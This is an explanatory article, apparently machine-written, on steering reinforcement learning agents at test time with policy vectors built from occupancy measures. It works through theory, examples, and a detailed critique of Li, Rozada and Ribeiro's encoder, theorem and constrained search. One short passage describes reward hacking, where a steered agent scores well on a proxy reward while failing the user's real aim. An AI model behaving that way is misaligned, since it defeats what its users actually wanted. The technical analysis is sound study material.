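# Steering reinforcement learning agents at test time with policy representations learned from occupancy measures

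## Policies, occupancy measures and steering at test time

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a simulated animal or a program that runs a building's heating, learns how to act from rewards. The agent observes its state, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to earn as much reward as possible over time. This produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

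Reinforcement learning usually produces one policy for one reward function. If the user later wants a robot to walk more slowly or avoid a certain patch of floor, someone has to change the reward and train again. Some methods are designed to avoid this retraining. They train a network once on many behaviours, represent each behaviour as a fixed-length list of numbers (a policy vector), and handle a new request by choosing a new vector without changing the network. Most of them build on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

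### The task and the measure

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a starting distribution μ, rewards r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The environment draws the first state from μ. At each step, in state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy π(a|s) and collects the reward r(s,a), and the environment draws the next state s′ from P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

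*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) sets out a general version in which rewards and policies may change with time and the task may end at a fixed step. Work on steering mostly uses the version without an end, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, averaged over the starting distribution.

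The discounted state-action occupancy measure is

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γ^t Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to one, so d is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, offer a helpful reading. Let the agent run, and stop it at a random moment, with probability (1 − γ)γ^t of stopping at step t. Then d(s,a) is the chance of catching it in state s taking action a. Some authors drop the factor, in which case the entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Nothing of substance hangs on the choice, but figures from different papers can differ by that multiple.

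The measure is useful because value is linear in it. Write the expected discounted reward as a sum over time steps. At each step the expected reward is the sum over all pairs (s,a) of the probability of that pair times r(s,a). Now swap the two sums, which is legitimate because rewards are bounded and the discounted series converges. The rewards come out in front, and what multiplies each r(s,a) is exactly d(s,a):

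(1 − γ) × value = Σ d(s,a) r(s,a).

The left side is the normalised value. Once d is known, computing the policy's value under any reward function takes one weighted sum and no further runs of the agent.

### Which measures are possible

Not every distribution over state-action pairs is the occupancy measure of some policy. An agent cannot spend most of its time in a room that it can barely get into. The constraint is a balance of inflow and outflow, one equation per state:

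Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The left side is the discounted share of time in s. The first term on the right comes from runs that start in s, and the second from arrivals out of other pairs (or the same one) a step earlier. The equation follows from the definition: split off the term for t = 0, and what remains is γ times the same series pushed through one transition.

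*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Li, 2026) writes all of these equations as a single matrix equation, (D − γP)x = α, with x ≥ 0. Here x is the measure without the normalising factor, D is a matrix of zeros and ones that sums x over the actions in each state, and α is the starting distribution. The equation depends on the transitions, the starting distribution and the discount but not on the reward, so two tasks in the same environment that differ only in their rewards have the same set of possible measures.

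Linear equations together with the condition that no entry is negative cut out a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Convexity means that any weighted average of two valid measures is itself valid. The passage also works in reverse. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use an earlier theorem of Syed and colleagues by which every point of the set belongs to a policy, and a simple division recovers it:

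π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ d(s,a′),

with the sum over all actions a′ in s. Finding the best policy for a reward thus becomes a linear program, the maximisation of a weighted sum over a polytope. For tasks with a fixed end, Guo and Laurière prove that the exchange survives imperfect solutions: a measure within ε of the best yields a policy within ε of the best, and the other way round.

Although the set of occupancy measures is convex, Milosevic and Scherf point out that the map from a network's weights to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex. A straight line between two sets of weights can therefore pass through behaviour that resembles neither end. Learning a latent space of policy vectors is an attempt to recover some of the structure that the weights lack. Experiments are needed to show whether this works, since the vectors do not automatically inherit the convexity of the occupancy measures.

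### A two-state example

In an example environment with two states, A and B, and discount factor γ = 0.9, the agent starts in A. At each step in A, it moves to B with probability p and otherwise stays. Once in B, it never leaves.

The probability of still being in A after t steps is (1 − p)^t. Adding up the discounted series gives

d(A) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − p)),

where d(A) is the total over both actions in A. For p = 0.5 this comes to 0.1/0.55, or 0.18, which leaves d(B) = 0.82. The agent behaves evenly at each step and still spends more than four fifths of its discounted time in B, because B keeps what it catches. If each step in A earns a reward of 1 and each step in B earns nothing, the normalised value is 0.18 and the ordinary value is 1.8.

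The extreme policies are p = 0, which never leaves A and has d(A) = 1, and p = 1, which leaves on the first move and has d(A) = 0.1. Averaging their measures gives 0.5 for (A, stay), 0.05 for (A, go) and 0.45 for B. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, some policy produces this average, and the division above gives p = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11 for that policy.

Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would have given p = 1/2, a very different agent. The results differ because the recovered policy weights each original policy by the discounted time it spends in A, and the agent that stays spends ten times as much there as the agent that leaves. "Halfway between two behaviours" therefore has at least two meanings, and interpolating between policy vectors might match either or neither.

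The flow equations also determine which requests are impossible. In this environment, they imply that d(A, go) = 0.1 − 0.1 × d(A, stay), so the valid measures form a line segment and d(A, go) can never exceed 0.1. If a user asked for 0.2, no search through policy vectors could find a policy that achieves it.

An occupancy measure determines every expected return, but not how returns vary from run to run. Tossing a coin once at the start to decide whether to stay forever or leave at once produces exactly the averaged measure, and so does the policy with p = 1/11. Under the reward of 1 per step in A, both have a value of 5.5. But the coin-tosser earns either 10 or 1, with a standard deviation of 4.5, while the other agent's returns have a standard deviation of about 2.8. The occupancy measure d is therefore not enough for a user who cares about the worst run rather than the average one.

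### What the measure leaves open

The division that recovers a policy from an occupancy measure is undefined in states where the measure has no mass. Guo and Laurière therefore recover a set of policies, allowing any choice of action in those states. Ho and Ermon state that the recovered policy is the only one with that occupancy measure, which is true when the agent has some chance of reaching every state.

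The gap matters for safety. Suppose that B contains a button the agent can press. With p = 0 the agent never reaches B, so a policy that would always press the button has the same occupancy measure as an otherwise identical policy that would never press it. The two policies therefore have the same value under every reward function, including one that severely punishes pressing, and no representation computed from the measure alone can distinguish them. They behave differently only if something puts the agent in B, such as a shove or a new starting position, and the agent then follows whatever behaviour the decoder happened to produce for B.

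Finite data widens this gap. Ho and Ermon observe that, in a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves most entries of the expert's estimated measure at exactly zero, only because the samples are limited. A state the policy rarely visits can look the same as one it never visits.

The other limit is that an occupancy measure holds only for the environment it was computed in. If the door to B sticks, so that going works only half the time, d(A) rises from 0.18 to 0.31 even though the policy still has p = 0.5. If instead half of all runs start in B, d(A) falls to 0.09. In both cases the old measure no longer satisfies the environment's flow equations, so values computed from it are wrong. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) accordingly states the one-to-one match between policies and measures only for a single environment.

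A robot's dynamics routinely change as its joints wear and its load varies. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at the usual values and at double. Performance improved when the agents had a memory of recent observations and actions, from which they could in effect infer the current dynamics. The memory had to be added because the occupancy measure itself does not protect an agent against changes in the environment.

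### Starting from a given state and action

The occupancy measure describes a policy as a whole, but it does not directly give a ranking of the actions available to the agent at a particular moment. Ranking them requires the successor measure, which is the occupancy measure computed from a particular starting state and first action, with the agent following its policy from then on. Averaging the successor measure over the starting distribution and the policy's first action, as Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) do in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, gives the occupancy measure d.

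In the two-state example with p = 0.5, an agent that begins by staying spends 0.26 of its discounted time in A, and one that begins by going spends 0.10. The average is 0.18, as before. Staying is therefore the better first move if the reward is in A, and going is better if it is in B. The agent can use these two numbers to improve on its own policy for a reward it did not see in training.

The idea goes back to Peter Dayan, who in 1993 described each state by a prediction of the states that would follow it. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) represents these predictions as a matrix M whose entries give the expected discounted time spent in each later state. The values of all states under a reward vector R are then the product MR. An agent can learn M without seeing any reward, because every observed transition shows something about how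 to reach some state. In continuous spaces, a random path almost never hits one exact point, so a naive learner that waits for a reward there learns nothing. Blier and colleagues derive learning rules whose estimates keep a finite variance in such spaces.

With a thousand state-action pairs, the table for a single policy has a million entries, so practical systems compress it, for instance by a low-rank factorisation.

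Successor features compress the occupancy measure in a different way. A modest number of features φ describe each transition, such as forward speed or contact with an object, and the successor features ψ are the expected discounted sums of these features from a given state and action onwards. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w, so the expected return after a state and action is ψ·w. This separates the dynamics, captured by ψ, from the user's wishes, expressed by w. Their illustration is an animal that values water and food differently as it grows thirsty or hungry, so that w changes while the dynamics stay the same.

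If φ has a separate entry for every possible state-action pair, ψ is the successor measure again, up to the factor (1 − γ). With fewer features, ψ loses some of that information. Ho and Ermon note that in imitation learning, when the features cannot express what the expert cares about, a learner can do at least as well as the expert on every feature and still behave differently. A steering system built on features for speed and posture therefore cannot be relied on to respect a preference about noise.

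Barreto and colleagues also prove an early guarantee for behaviour assembled at test time from a library of policies with known successor features. In each state, the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated return under any of these policies for the new w. The resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, to within 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε bounds the error in the estimated returns. This margin is 20ε at γ = 0.9 and 200ε at γ = 0.99. The guarantee compares the new policy only with the library, so it is weak if the library's policies are poor.

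### Steering at test time

Test-time steering means changing a trained system's behaviour by changing its policy vector while keeping the network's weights fixed. In robotics, *From Noise to Control* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder that turns each demonstration into a vector, so that distances between vectors track distances between the physical trajectories, and a policy that takes the vector as an input. When a new obstacle blocks the old routes, the system encodes one new demonstration as a first guess, then adjusts the vector by gradient descent through the frozen policy. This system does not use occupancy measures, but it also learns the policy and its vector representation during training and changes only the vector at test time.

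The field uses the word "steering" more loosely than this definition. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies it to small trained updates to the weights of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. An adjustable setting controls how much of the update to apply, from none to all. Adjusting it requires no new training, but it does change the weights, and each new style needs its own update.

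Steering is harder to distinguish from ordinary conditioning, since a policy vector is also an input. A goal-conditioned policy takes a description of the desired outcome, in words or as an image, and learns how to act on the descriptions it sees during training. Du and Song (2025) object in *DynaGuide* that the designer must then foresee the goals people will want. Their method leaves the base policy unchanged and adjusts its actions at run time, using a separate model that predicts outcomes. When the goal images were of low quality, with the robot's pose and other irrelevant details scrambled, this method did 5.4 times better than a goal-conditioned policy. It steers without a policy vector, but the weakness they found in goal conditioning is general.

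Policy vectors are distinctive because training, rather than a list of labels, determines the behaviour each one represents. At test time, a user's request may take a form not used in training, such as a limit on energy use or an objective that is not a sum of rewards. A formula or a search must then translate the request into a vector, which can only produce behaviour that the network has learned.

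A stricter term is zero-shot, which means producing a policy for a new request with no further training or new interaction with the environment. A system that tries out twenty vectors on the real robot and keeps the best one steers at test time but is not zero-shot. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) also exclude planning, in the sense of composing new behaviour by reasoning through a model of the world. They find the boundary unclear for searches over behaviours that the system already contains. They propose "instant extraction" as the strictest standard, where the computation needed to find a policy does not grow with the number of policies represented. A formula that turns a reward into a vector meets this standard, unlike a search through the latent space.

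### Two senses of fidelity

"Faithful" can mean two things here, and good results on one are weak evidence for the other. Reconstruction fidelity is how closely the policy decoded from a vector behaves like the policy that was encoded. Objective fidelity is how well the steered policy achieves what the user asked for, measured in the environment. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (Li, Rozada and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a similar split in training, with one loss for recovering a policy's actions and another for arranging vectors by their policies' returns and predicting those returns.

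How accurately a decoder reconstructs a policy depends on whether we measure the error in action probabilities or in the time spent in each state. In the two-state example, suppose the decoder's error in the probability p of leaving A is one percentage point. If the original policy has p = 0.50 and the decoded one has p = 0.51, the share of time in A falls by about 0.3 points. If the original policy never leaves A and the decoded one leaves with probability 0.01, the share falls from 100 to 92 per cent, nearly thirty times as large a change for the same error in action probabilities. If the agent must avoid B, a decoder that reproduces action probabilities accurately may therefore still be unsafe.

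Objective fidelity can fail even when reconstruction is perfect. A search usually looks for vectors with a favourable learned value estimate, and some estimates will be favourable because they are wrong. The vector it finds also may not encode any policy in the training data. Reconstruction tests on the training policies do not cover such a vector, since there is no original policy to compare it with. The only direct check is to run the steered policy and measure the result.

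Even that check is only as good as the user's request. If the user specifies a proxy reward that matches the true objective imperfectly, the system may score well on the proxy while doing worse on what the user wanted. This is reward hacking, and a more exact steering mechanism does not prevent it, because the mechanism still optimizes the stated reward.

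## Li, Rozada and Ribeiro: turning samples of behaviour into a policy vector

Using a list of the policy network's weights as the policy vector is the most obvious choice, but it works badly. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) point out in *Policy Evaluation Networks* that the list can be intractably long and that flattening the network into one list loses the dependencies between its layers. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) adds that many different weight settings compute exactly the same policy, so two agents that behave identically can have very different lists.

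Harb and colleagues instead represent a policy by the actions it outputs on a small set of artificial states, called probing states. A second network predicts the policy's return from these concatenated actions, and training adjusts the probing states along with the predictor so that the actions become informative. Harb and colleagues then improve a policy by gradient ascent through the trained predictor, without collecting new training data. This changes the policy's weights, so it is not strictly test-time steering, but it carries the same risk. The ascent can reach regions where the predictor was trained on few policies, and they suggest limiting the number of steps and checking periodically that real performance is still rising.

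Other researchers learned the vector from recorded behaviour, which doesn't require access to the network. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (2018) encodes whole episodes, using a loss that pulls episodes by the same agent together and pushes episodes by different agents apart. In *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020), Tang, Meng and colleagues compressed either more than 10,000 network weights or a set of state-action pairs, and used the result as an extra input to a value function. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) describes each agent by a statistical model of the states it visits. That approach scaled to thousands of policies but needed extensive sampling of the environment.

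The closest forerunner, *π2vec* (Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023), predicts which robot policies will do well before anyone runs them. It describes a policy by its effects rather than by a vector of its actions, because two policies that both act at random behave alike in practice but have different lists of actions. A pretrained vision network turns each camera image into features φ. For each policy, the method estimates successor features from a fixed dataset and averages them over a set of states drawn from that dataset, using the same set for every policy. Up to a constant factor, this average is the expected value of φ under the policy's occupancy measure, with the chosen states as the starting distribution.

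On a real robot that inserts gears, the predicted ranking of unseen policies had a correlation of 0.62 with the true ranking, against −0.55 for action vectors. On a block-stacking task, the two kinds of vector performed about equally well (0.78 and 0.79). Replacing the image features on that task with differences between successive images cut the correlation to 0.03, so the results depend heavily on the choice of features. Scarpellini and colleagues have to choose the features by testing on policies whose returns they already know. They use their vector only for prediction and have no decoder to turn it back into a policy.

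### The vector as an expected feature

Li and colleagues add the decoder and learn the features instead of choosing them. They define the vector of a policy π as

h = E[f(s,a)], with (s,a) drawn from the occupancy measure d.

The feature map f turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers. With finitely many pairs, h is the sum of d(s,a) f(s,a) over all of them. If f is the feature map φ used to define successor features, h is (1 − γ) times the successor features averaged over the starting distribution and first action.

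For a fixed f, this h is linear in d. The vector for an average of occupancy measures is therefore the average of their vectors, so the exact h would map the convex set of measures to a convex set of vectors. As with successor features, h loses any information that f does not capture.

Nobody can compute h exactly for a simulated robot, because d is unknown. What a researcher has is a set of N state-action pairs recorded while the policy ran. The estimate is a weighted sum,

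ĥ = Σ w(sₙ,aₙ | D) f(sₙ,aₙ),

where D is the whole set of samples and the weight of each pair may depend on all the others. Equal weights of 1/N give the ordinary sample average, whose error shrinks like 1/√N. Li and colleagues take their better weights from Oates, Girolami and Chopin (2014), in *Control Functionals for Monte Carlo Integration*, a method from statistics for estimating averages from few samples.

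The method uses an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein. If a probability density p is zero on the boundary of its domain, then for any smooth vector field v, the function ∇·v + v·∇log p has an expected value of zero under p. This holds because the function times p is the divergence of pv, whose integral equals the flow of pv out through the boundary, which is zero. Adding a constant c gives a flexible family of functions whose expected value is c. To estimate the expected value of a function f, the method fits a member of this family to f on part of the samples, takes c as a first estimate, and uses the remaining samples to correct for the misfit. The final estimate is a weighted sum of the observed values of f, with weights that add up to one.

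### Theorem 2.1 and its assumptions

The paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 2.1, concerns a network that learns both the weights and the feature map. It assumes that states and actions lie in a compact (closed and bounded) region. The kernel, a function that measures how similar two pairs are and so fixes how smooth f must be, has to be bounded and twice continuously differentiable. Every policy's occupancy measure must have a continuously differentiable density that vanishes on the boundary of the region. Then for any ε > 0 there are network parameters such that, for all the policies at once,

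‖h̃ − h‖ ≤ C/N + ε,

where h̃ is the network's output and C does not depend on the policy.

The proof compares both h̃ and h with the ideal weighted sum and bounds the two differences separately. The difference between the ideal sum and h is a sampling error, for which Li and colleagues cite the 2014 result and write C/N. The difference between the network and the ideal sum is an approximation error, which splits into an error in the weights and an error in the features. Each can be made smaller than ε/2, because networks that process sets can approximate any continuous, order-independent function of a set, and ordinary networks can approximate any continuous f on a compact region.

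The C/N term shrinks faster than the cited theorem supports. Oates and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is of order N^(−7/6), so the typical error, its square root, is about N^(−0.58), only slightly better than a plain average. Cutting the error tenfold takes 10 times as many samples at a rate of 1/N, about 52 times as many at N^(−0.58), and 100 times as many with a plain average. The 2014 bound also holds on average over random draws, whereas Theorem 2.1 is worded as if it held for every draw. It can't hold for every draw, because all N samples may fall in one corner of the region by chance.

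Sharper rates are known, but only for much smoother functions. *Convergence Rates for a Class of Estimators Based on Stein's Method* (Oates, Cockayne and colleagues, 2016) obtains an error of roughly N^(−1/2 − min(a,b)/d), where d is the number of dimensions, and a and b count the derivatives that the density and the kernel have beyond the minimum. HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner in the main experiments, has 17 state variables and 6 joint torques, so d = 23. Reaching 1/N would therefore require at least 12 extra derivatives of both the density and the kernel. Theorem 2.1 assumes none, and at a = b = 0 the formula gives no gain over the plain average. In simulations, the method already showed no improvement in three or four dimensions.

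A deeper problem is that the ideal weights depend on the gradient of log p, which the network does not receive. The gradient appears in the Stein kernel used to build the weights. The method was designed for Bayesian statistics, where p has a known formula up to a constant and the gradient is easy to compute, but for a robot, p is the unknown occupancy measure. The proof nevertheless treats the weights as a function of the samples alone. Two policies with different densities can produce the same N samples, and their ideal weights would then differ, but the network must give the same output for both. The network could estimate the density from the samples, but this would add an error that neither C/N nor ε includes.

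The boundary condition can also conflict with the 2014 theorem's requirement that the Stein kernel stay bounded. If a density falls to zero at the edge of a bounded region, its logarithm falls to minus infinity over a finite distance, so the gradient of the logarithm grows without limit. The Stein kernel then does too, unless the underlying kernel shrinks towards the edge to compensate. The 2016 analysis instead assumes that the density stays positive up to the boundary and that the kernel vanishes there.

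Ordinary controllers do not fit either version well. A deterministic policy takes one action in each state, so its occupancy measure lies on a thin surface in the space of state-action pairs and has no density. A policy that often demands the maximum torque concentrates probability exactly on the boundary of the action space, and fast runners probably do this more than slow ones. Theorem 2.1 is therefore better read as a reason to use a set-based encoder than as an error bar on any particular policy vector. It also shows only that good parameters exist, and training may not find them.

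### What the encoder receives in practice

The trained encoder is a transformer that reads 32 state-action pairs from one trajectory. A small network turns each pair into 32 numbers, two attention layers let the pairs influence one another, and an extra learned token gathers information from all of them. The encoder is not given the order of the pairs, so shuffling them does not change its output, which is a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 32 entries of the policy vector. Because the attention layers are not linear in the samples, encoding a mixture of behaviours need not give the same mixture of their policy vectors, and the convexity of the exact h is lost.

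The theorem requires independent draws from d, but the pairs come from a single run, in which neighbouring states resemble each other. Oates and colleagues extended their 2016 rates to correlated samples, but only for chains that look statistically the same in reverse, and a running gait does not.

The samples are also not discounted. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps make up 63 per cent of the discounted occupancy measure, but 10 per cent of uniform draws from a run of 1,000 steps. The returns used as training labels are undiscounted too, so they are consistent with the inputs, but neither matches the definition of h. In environments where a fall ends the run, the total return also depends on the run's length, which 32 unordered pairs do not show directly.

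With so few pairs, the sample can easily miss rare behaviour. If a policy spends 1 per cent of its steps in a dangerous region, 32 roughly independent draws will include none from that region 72 per cent of the time.

### Recovering the actions

Training minimises the sum of several losses, and the first makes the vector sufficient to reproduce the policy. The encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress its input into a random vector and rebuild the input from it. The decoder receives a state s and a vector h̃ drawn from the encoder's distribution, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions. The first loss, the reconstruction term, is −log π(a|s,h̃), where (s,a) is another pair from the same trajectory. It is small when the decoder gives high probability to the action the original policy took. Because s always comes from the recorded trajectory,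 this loss does not constrain the decoder in states the policy never visited.

The other term in this loss is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution lies from a standard Gaussian. It pulls the distributions for all policies towards the same Gaussian and keeps each from shrinking to a single point. The decoder must therefore produce sensible outputs across a neighbourhood of each vector, which a later search through the space needs. Li and colleagues raise β from 0 to 0.05 during training so that the encoder can arrange the vectors before the pull towards the Gaussian takes effect.

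### Ordering the vectors by return

Training an autoencoder does not in itself place policies with similar returns near each other. To do this, Li and colleagues use a loss from *Rank-N-Contrast*, which Zha, Cao and colleagues (2022) designed for tasks such as estimating a person's age from a photograph. The loss takes each item in a batch as an anchor. It compares every other item j with all the items whose labels are at least as far from the anchor's label as j's is, and penalises the network unless j is the closest of them to the anchor in the learned space. Here the labels are returns, and each reward function has its own loss, applied to a projection z of the policy vector.

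Suppose policies A, B and C have forward returns of 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000, and that each z is a single number. With A as the anchor, B is nearer in return than C, and the loss term is

−log [ e^(−|AB|) / (e^(−|AB|) + e^(−|AC|)) ],

where |AB| is the distance between the two embeddings. Likewise, anchor B needs A closer than C, and anchor C needs B closer than A. (The remaining terms compare an item only with itself and equal zero.) If training has put A at 0, C at 1 and B at 2, the three terms are 1.31, 0.69 for anchor C, and 1.31 again for anchor B, a total of 3.32. Moving the policies into the right order, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 4, reduces the total to 0.49.

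The loss would still be 0.49 if C's return were 60,000, because it depends only on the ranking of the differences. Distance in this space therefore reflects the order of the policies' returns but not the size of the gaps between them. Doubling all the distances lowers the loss to 0.15, so the ordering loss pushes vectors outwards, against the pull of the KL term.

Zha and colleagues prove that a low enough loss produces a δ-ordered embedding, where δ lies between 0 and 1. They define similarity as the negative distance between two embeddings, divided by a temperature. For each anchor, the similarity of an item with a nearer label must exceed that of any item with a farther label by more than 1/δ. Items with equally distant labels must have similarities within δ of each other. Li and colleagues rely on this ordering to argue that small moves through the latent space will change returns steadily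 in one direction.

With their settings, the trained vectors cannot fully satisfy this ordering. A batch holds 64 trajectories, normally with 64 different returns. Relative to any anchor, these form a sequence of 63 steps, and each step needs a similarity gap of more than 1. At their temperature of 0.5, that is a distance of more than 0.5 per step, so the farthest embedding would have to be more than 31 units from the anchor. Yet they report that the policy vectors have an average length between 2 and 3, and two vectors of length 3 are at most 6 apart. Training can therefore achieve only a looser ordering. Even a perfect ordering would constrain only the policies in the data and not the points between them, so whether returns change smoothly along a path has to be tested by experiment.

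### Carrying the order back to the shared vector

The ordering loss acts on the projections, but a search moves the shared vector h. An unrestricted projection might satisfy the loss by magnifying tiny differences in h a hundredfold, leaving h as disordered as before. Li and colleagues therefore use a linear projection, z = Uh + b, and penalise the difference between UUᵀ and the identity matrix. When the penalty is zero, U is semi-orthonormal, meaning that its four rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The projection then gives the coordinates of h along four perpendicular directions in its 32-dimensional space, shifted by b but not stretched or shrunk.

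By Proposition 3.1, the distance between two projections equals the distance between the two policy vectors when only their components along those four directions are counted. Any ordering of the projections therefore also holds for the policy vectors along those directions. Two vectors that are close in all 32 dimensions must also be close in these four, which is the property a local search needs. The converse does not hold, because two runners with the same forward return can be far apart in the other 28 dimensions, as they should be if they reach that speed with different gaits.

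The last components are the return regressors, one per reward function, which predict a policy's return from its projection. Li and colleagues train them with squared error after freezing the encoder and the projections, so the regressors do not shape the latent space. The later search for policies under new limits follows the regressors' gradients.

### The policies in the data

The experiments use versions of standard simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, a hopper, a walker, an ant and a humanoid) with several rewards each. In HalfCheetah, one reward is forward speed and the other is minus the sum of squared torques, which penalises energy use. Public datasets contain trajectories from too few policies, so Li and colleagues made their own. They chose ten weightings of the rewards, trained an agent on each with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved checkpoints throughout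 training to cover poor behaviour as well as good.

In HalfCheetah, Li, Rozada and Ribeiro left out weightings that taught the agent to stand still. The remaining 8 gave 300 checkpoints each, and the researchers kept every fifth, which made 480 policies. The other environments have about 500 each. Every policy ran for 8,000 steps, or about 4 million transitions per environment.

The 480 policies come from only eight training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints within a run are presumably similar. All of them were learning to trade speed against energy. None was trained to run backwards or to keep the head low, so a search through the resulting space is unlikely to find such behaviour.

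### How well the decoder reproduces a policy

To test reconstruction, Li and colleagues encoded samples from a policy into a vector, ran the decoder with that vector in the simulator, and compared its return with the original policy's. In HalfCheetah, the two returns mostly differed by less than 10 per cent, for both weak and strong checkpoints. They report returns similar to the originals for the other bodies.

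This is good evidence that the vector captures how fast and how efficiently a policy runs. But comparing returns is a coarse measure of reconstruction fidelity, because very different gaits can have the same speed and energy use. A decoded policy could match the original on both returns while visiting states the original avoided. Comparing the states that the two policies visit would be a stricter test, and one method for compressing populations of policies trains its decoder to match them. Comparing returns also cannot show whether a vector inferred from one episode identifies the policy that produced it, a question that *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* examines with data ranging from chess to Formula 1.

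A 10 per cent margin may also be too loose for some uses. If a user needs the energy return to stay above −3,000 and the original policy scores −2,900, a decoded copy that is 10 per cent worse scores −3,190, which falls below the limit.

### Testing the geometry

To find out which parts of the method arrange the space of policy vectors by return, Li and colleagues froze each trained encoder and fitted a linear regression from the policy vector to the return. They tested the regression on policies that were not in the training data. Returns were scaled to unit variance, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

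| Version | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.029 | 0.201 |
| No orthonormality penalty on the projections | 0.053 | 0.232 |
| Mean pooling instead of attention | 0.081 | 0.289 |
| Plain VAE, without the ordering loss | 0.233 | 0.850 |

The ordering loss makes by far the largest difference. With it, a linear readout of the vector explains about 80 per cent of the variation in unseen policies' returns, compared with roughly 15 per cent without it. Part of this gap is expected, since the full method trains its encoder on returns and the plain VAE does not. The VAE's vectors may also contain information about returns that a linear regression cannot extract. Still, gradient search depends on returns varying simply across the space, which learning to copy actions evidently does not produce.

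Mean pooling processes each pair separately and takes the plain average, so it is the closest thing to the 1/√N estimator. Li and colleagues read its higher error as support for Theorem 2.1, but attention also lets the encoder respond to combinations of pairs, which an average of separately processed pairs captures less easily, and this alone could explain the gap. A direct test of the theorem would vary the number of samples and track how fast the error falls, but the context size is 32 in all environments. The orthonormality penalty improves the result from 0.232 to 0.201, but the reported figures have no error bars, and confirming such a small gain would take repeated training runs.

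Even the full method's error is seven times higher on unseen policies than on training policies. A test error of 0.201 means its predictions are typically off by about 0.45 standard deviations of the return. An error of that size would be noticeable when steering to a precise target, though the linear regression in this test is simpler than the regressors that guide the search.

Two-dimensional maps of the vectors agree with the table. In HalfCheetah, colouring the vectors by return shows a smooth gradient for the full method and a jumble for the plain VAE. The Hopper maps show separate clusters. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the mapping technique, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, and expect a stronger KL term and more varied policies to make the space more compact. If the gaps are real, a straight path between clusters crosses vectors that correspond to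 no policy in the data, and neither the decoder nor the regressors were trained on such vectors.

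## Li, Rozada and Ribeiro: steering a simulated runner under new limits

After training, a user can specify the returns they want, such as a HalfCheetah policy with a forward return of 6,000 and an energy return of at least −3,000. Over 1,000 steps, this means an average speed of 6 metres per second and a sum of squared torques that averages at most 3 per step. The simulator caps each of the six torques at 1, so the highest possible sum is 6 per step. To meet the request, Li and colleagues search for a suitable policy vector h while keeping every network weight fixed.

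### The request as an optimisation problem

The search uses the return regressors from training. Call their outputs v₁(h), the predicted forward return, and v₂(h), the predicted energy return. The problem is then to

minimise (v₁(h) − 6,000)², subject to c(h) = −3,000 − v₂(h) ≤ 0.

The function c is positive when the predicted energy return is below the limit. The target penalises errors in both directions, so a predicted forward return of 7,000 is as bad as one of 5,000, whereas the limit penalises errors in only one direction. Each further objective would add its own constraint.

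A search over occupancy measures would be a convex problem, so every local solution would also be global. This isn't guaranteed in the latent space, because the regressors may not be linear in h. A gradient search there can stop at a local solution that isn't global, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

Li and colleagues use a primal-dual method, which alternates between moving the vector and adjusting a multiplier λ. The multiplier is a non-negative number that sets how heavily a breach of the limit counts. Both enter a single function, the Lagrangian:

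L(h,λ) = (v₁(h) − target)² + λ c(h).

Each iteration has two steps, with step sizes η₁ and η₂:

1. Move the vector downhill on L, after applying a projection P to the gradient: h ← h − η₁ P ∇L.
2. Adjust the multiplier using the new vector: λ ← max(0, λ + η₂ c(h)).

While the vector breaks the limit, c is positive and λ grows, so later moves give more weight to saving energy. Once energy use falls below the limit, c is negative and λ shrinks, possibly to zero.

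Li and colleagues print a minus sign before the multiplier term, which is wrong for constraints written as c ≤ 0. A larger breach would lower L, so the first step would move towards breaches, and the second step would then raise λ and strengthen the effect. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a plus sign for the same kind of limit and updates λ in the same way. The minus is presumably a misprint, since the reported searches end within their limits.

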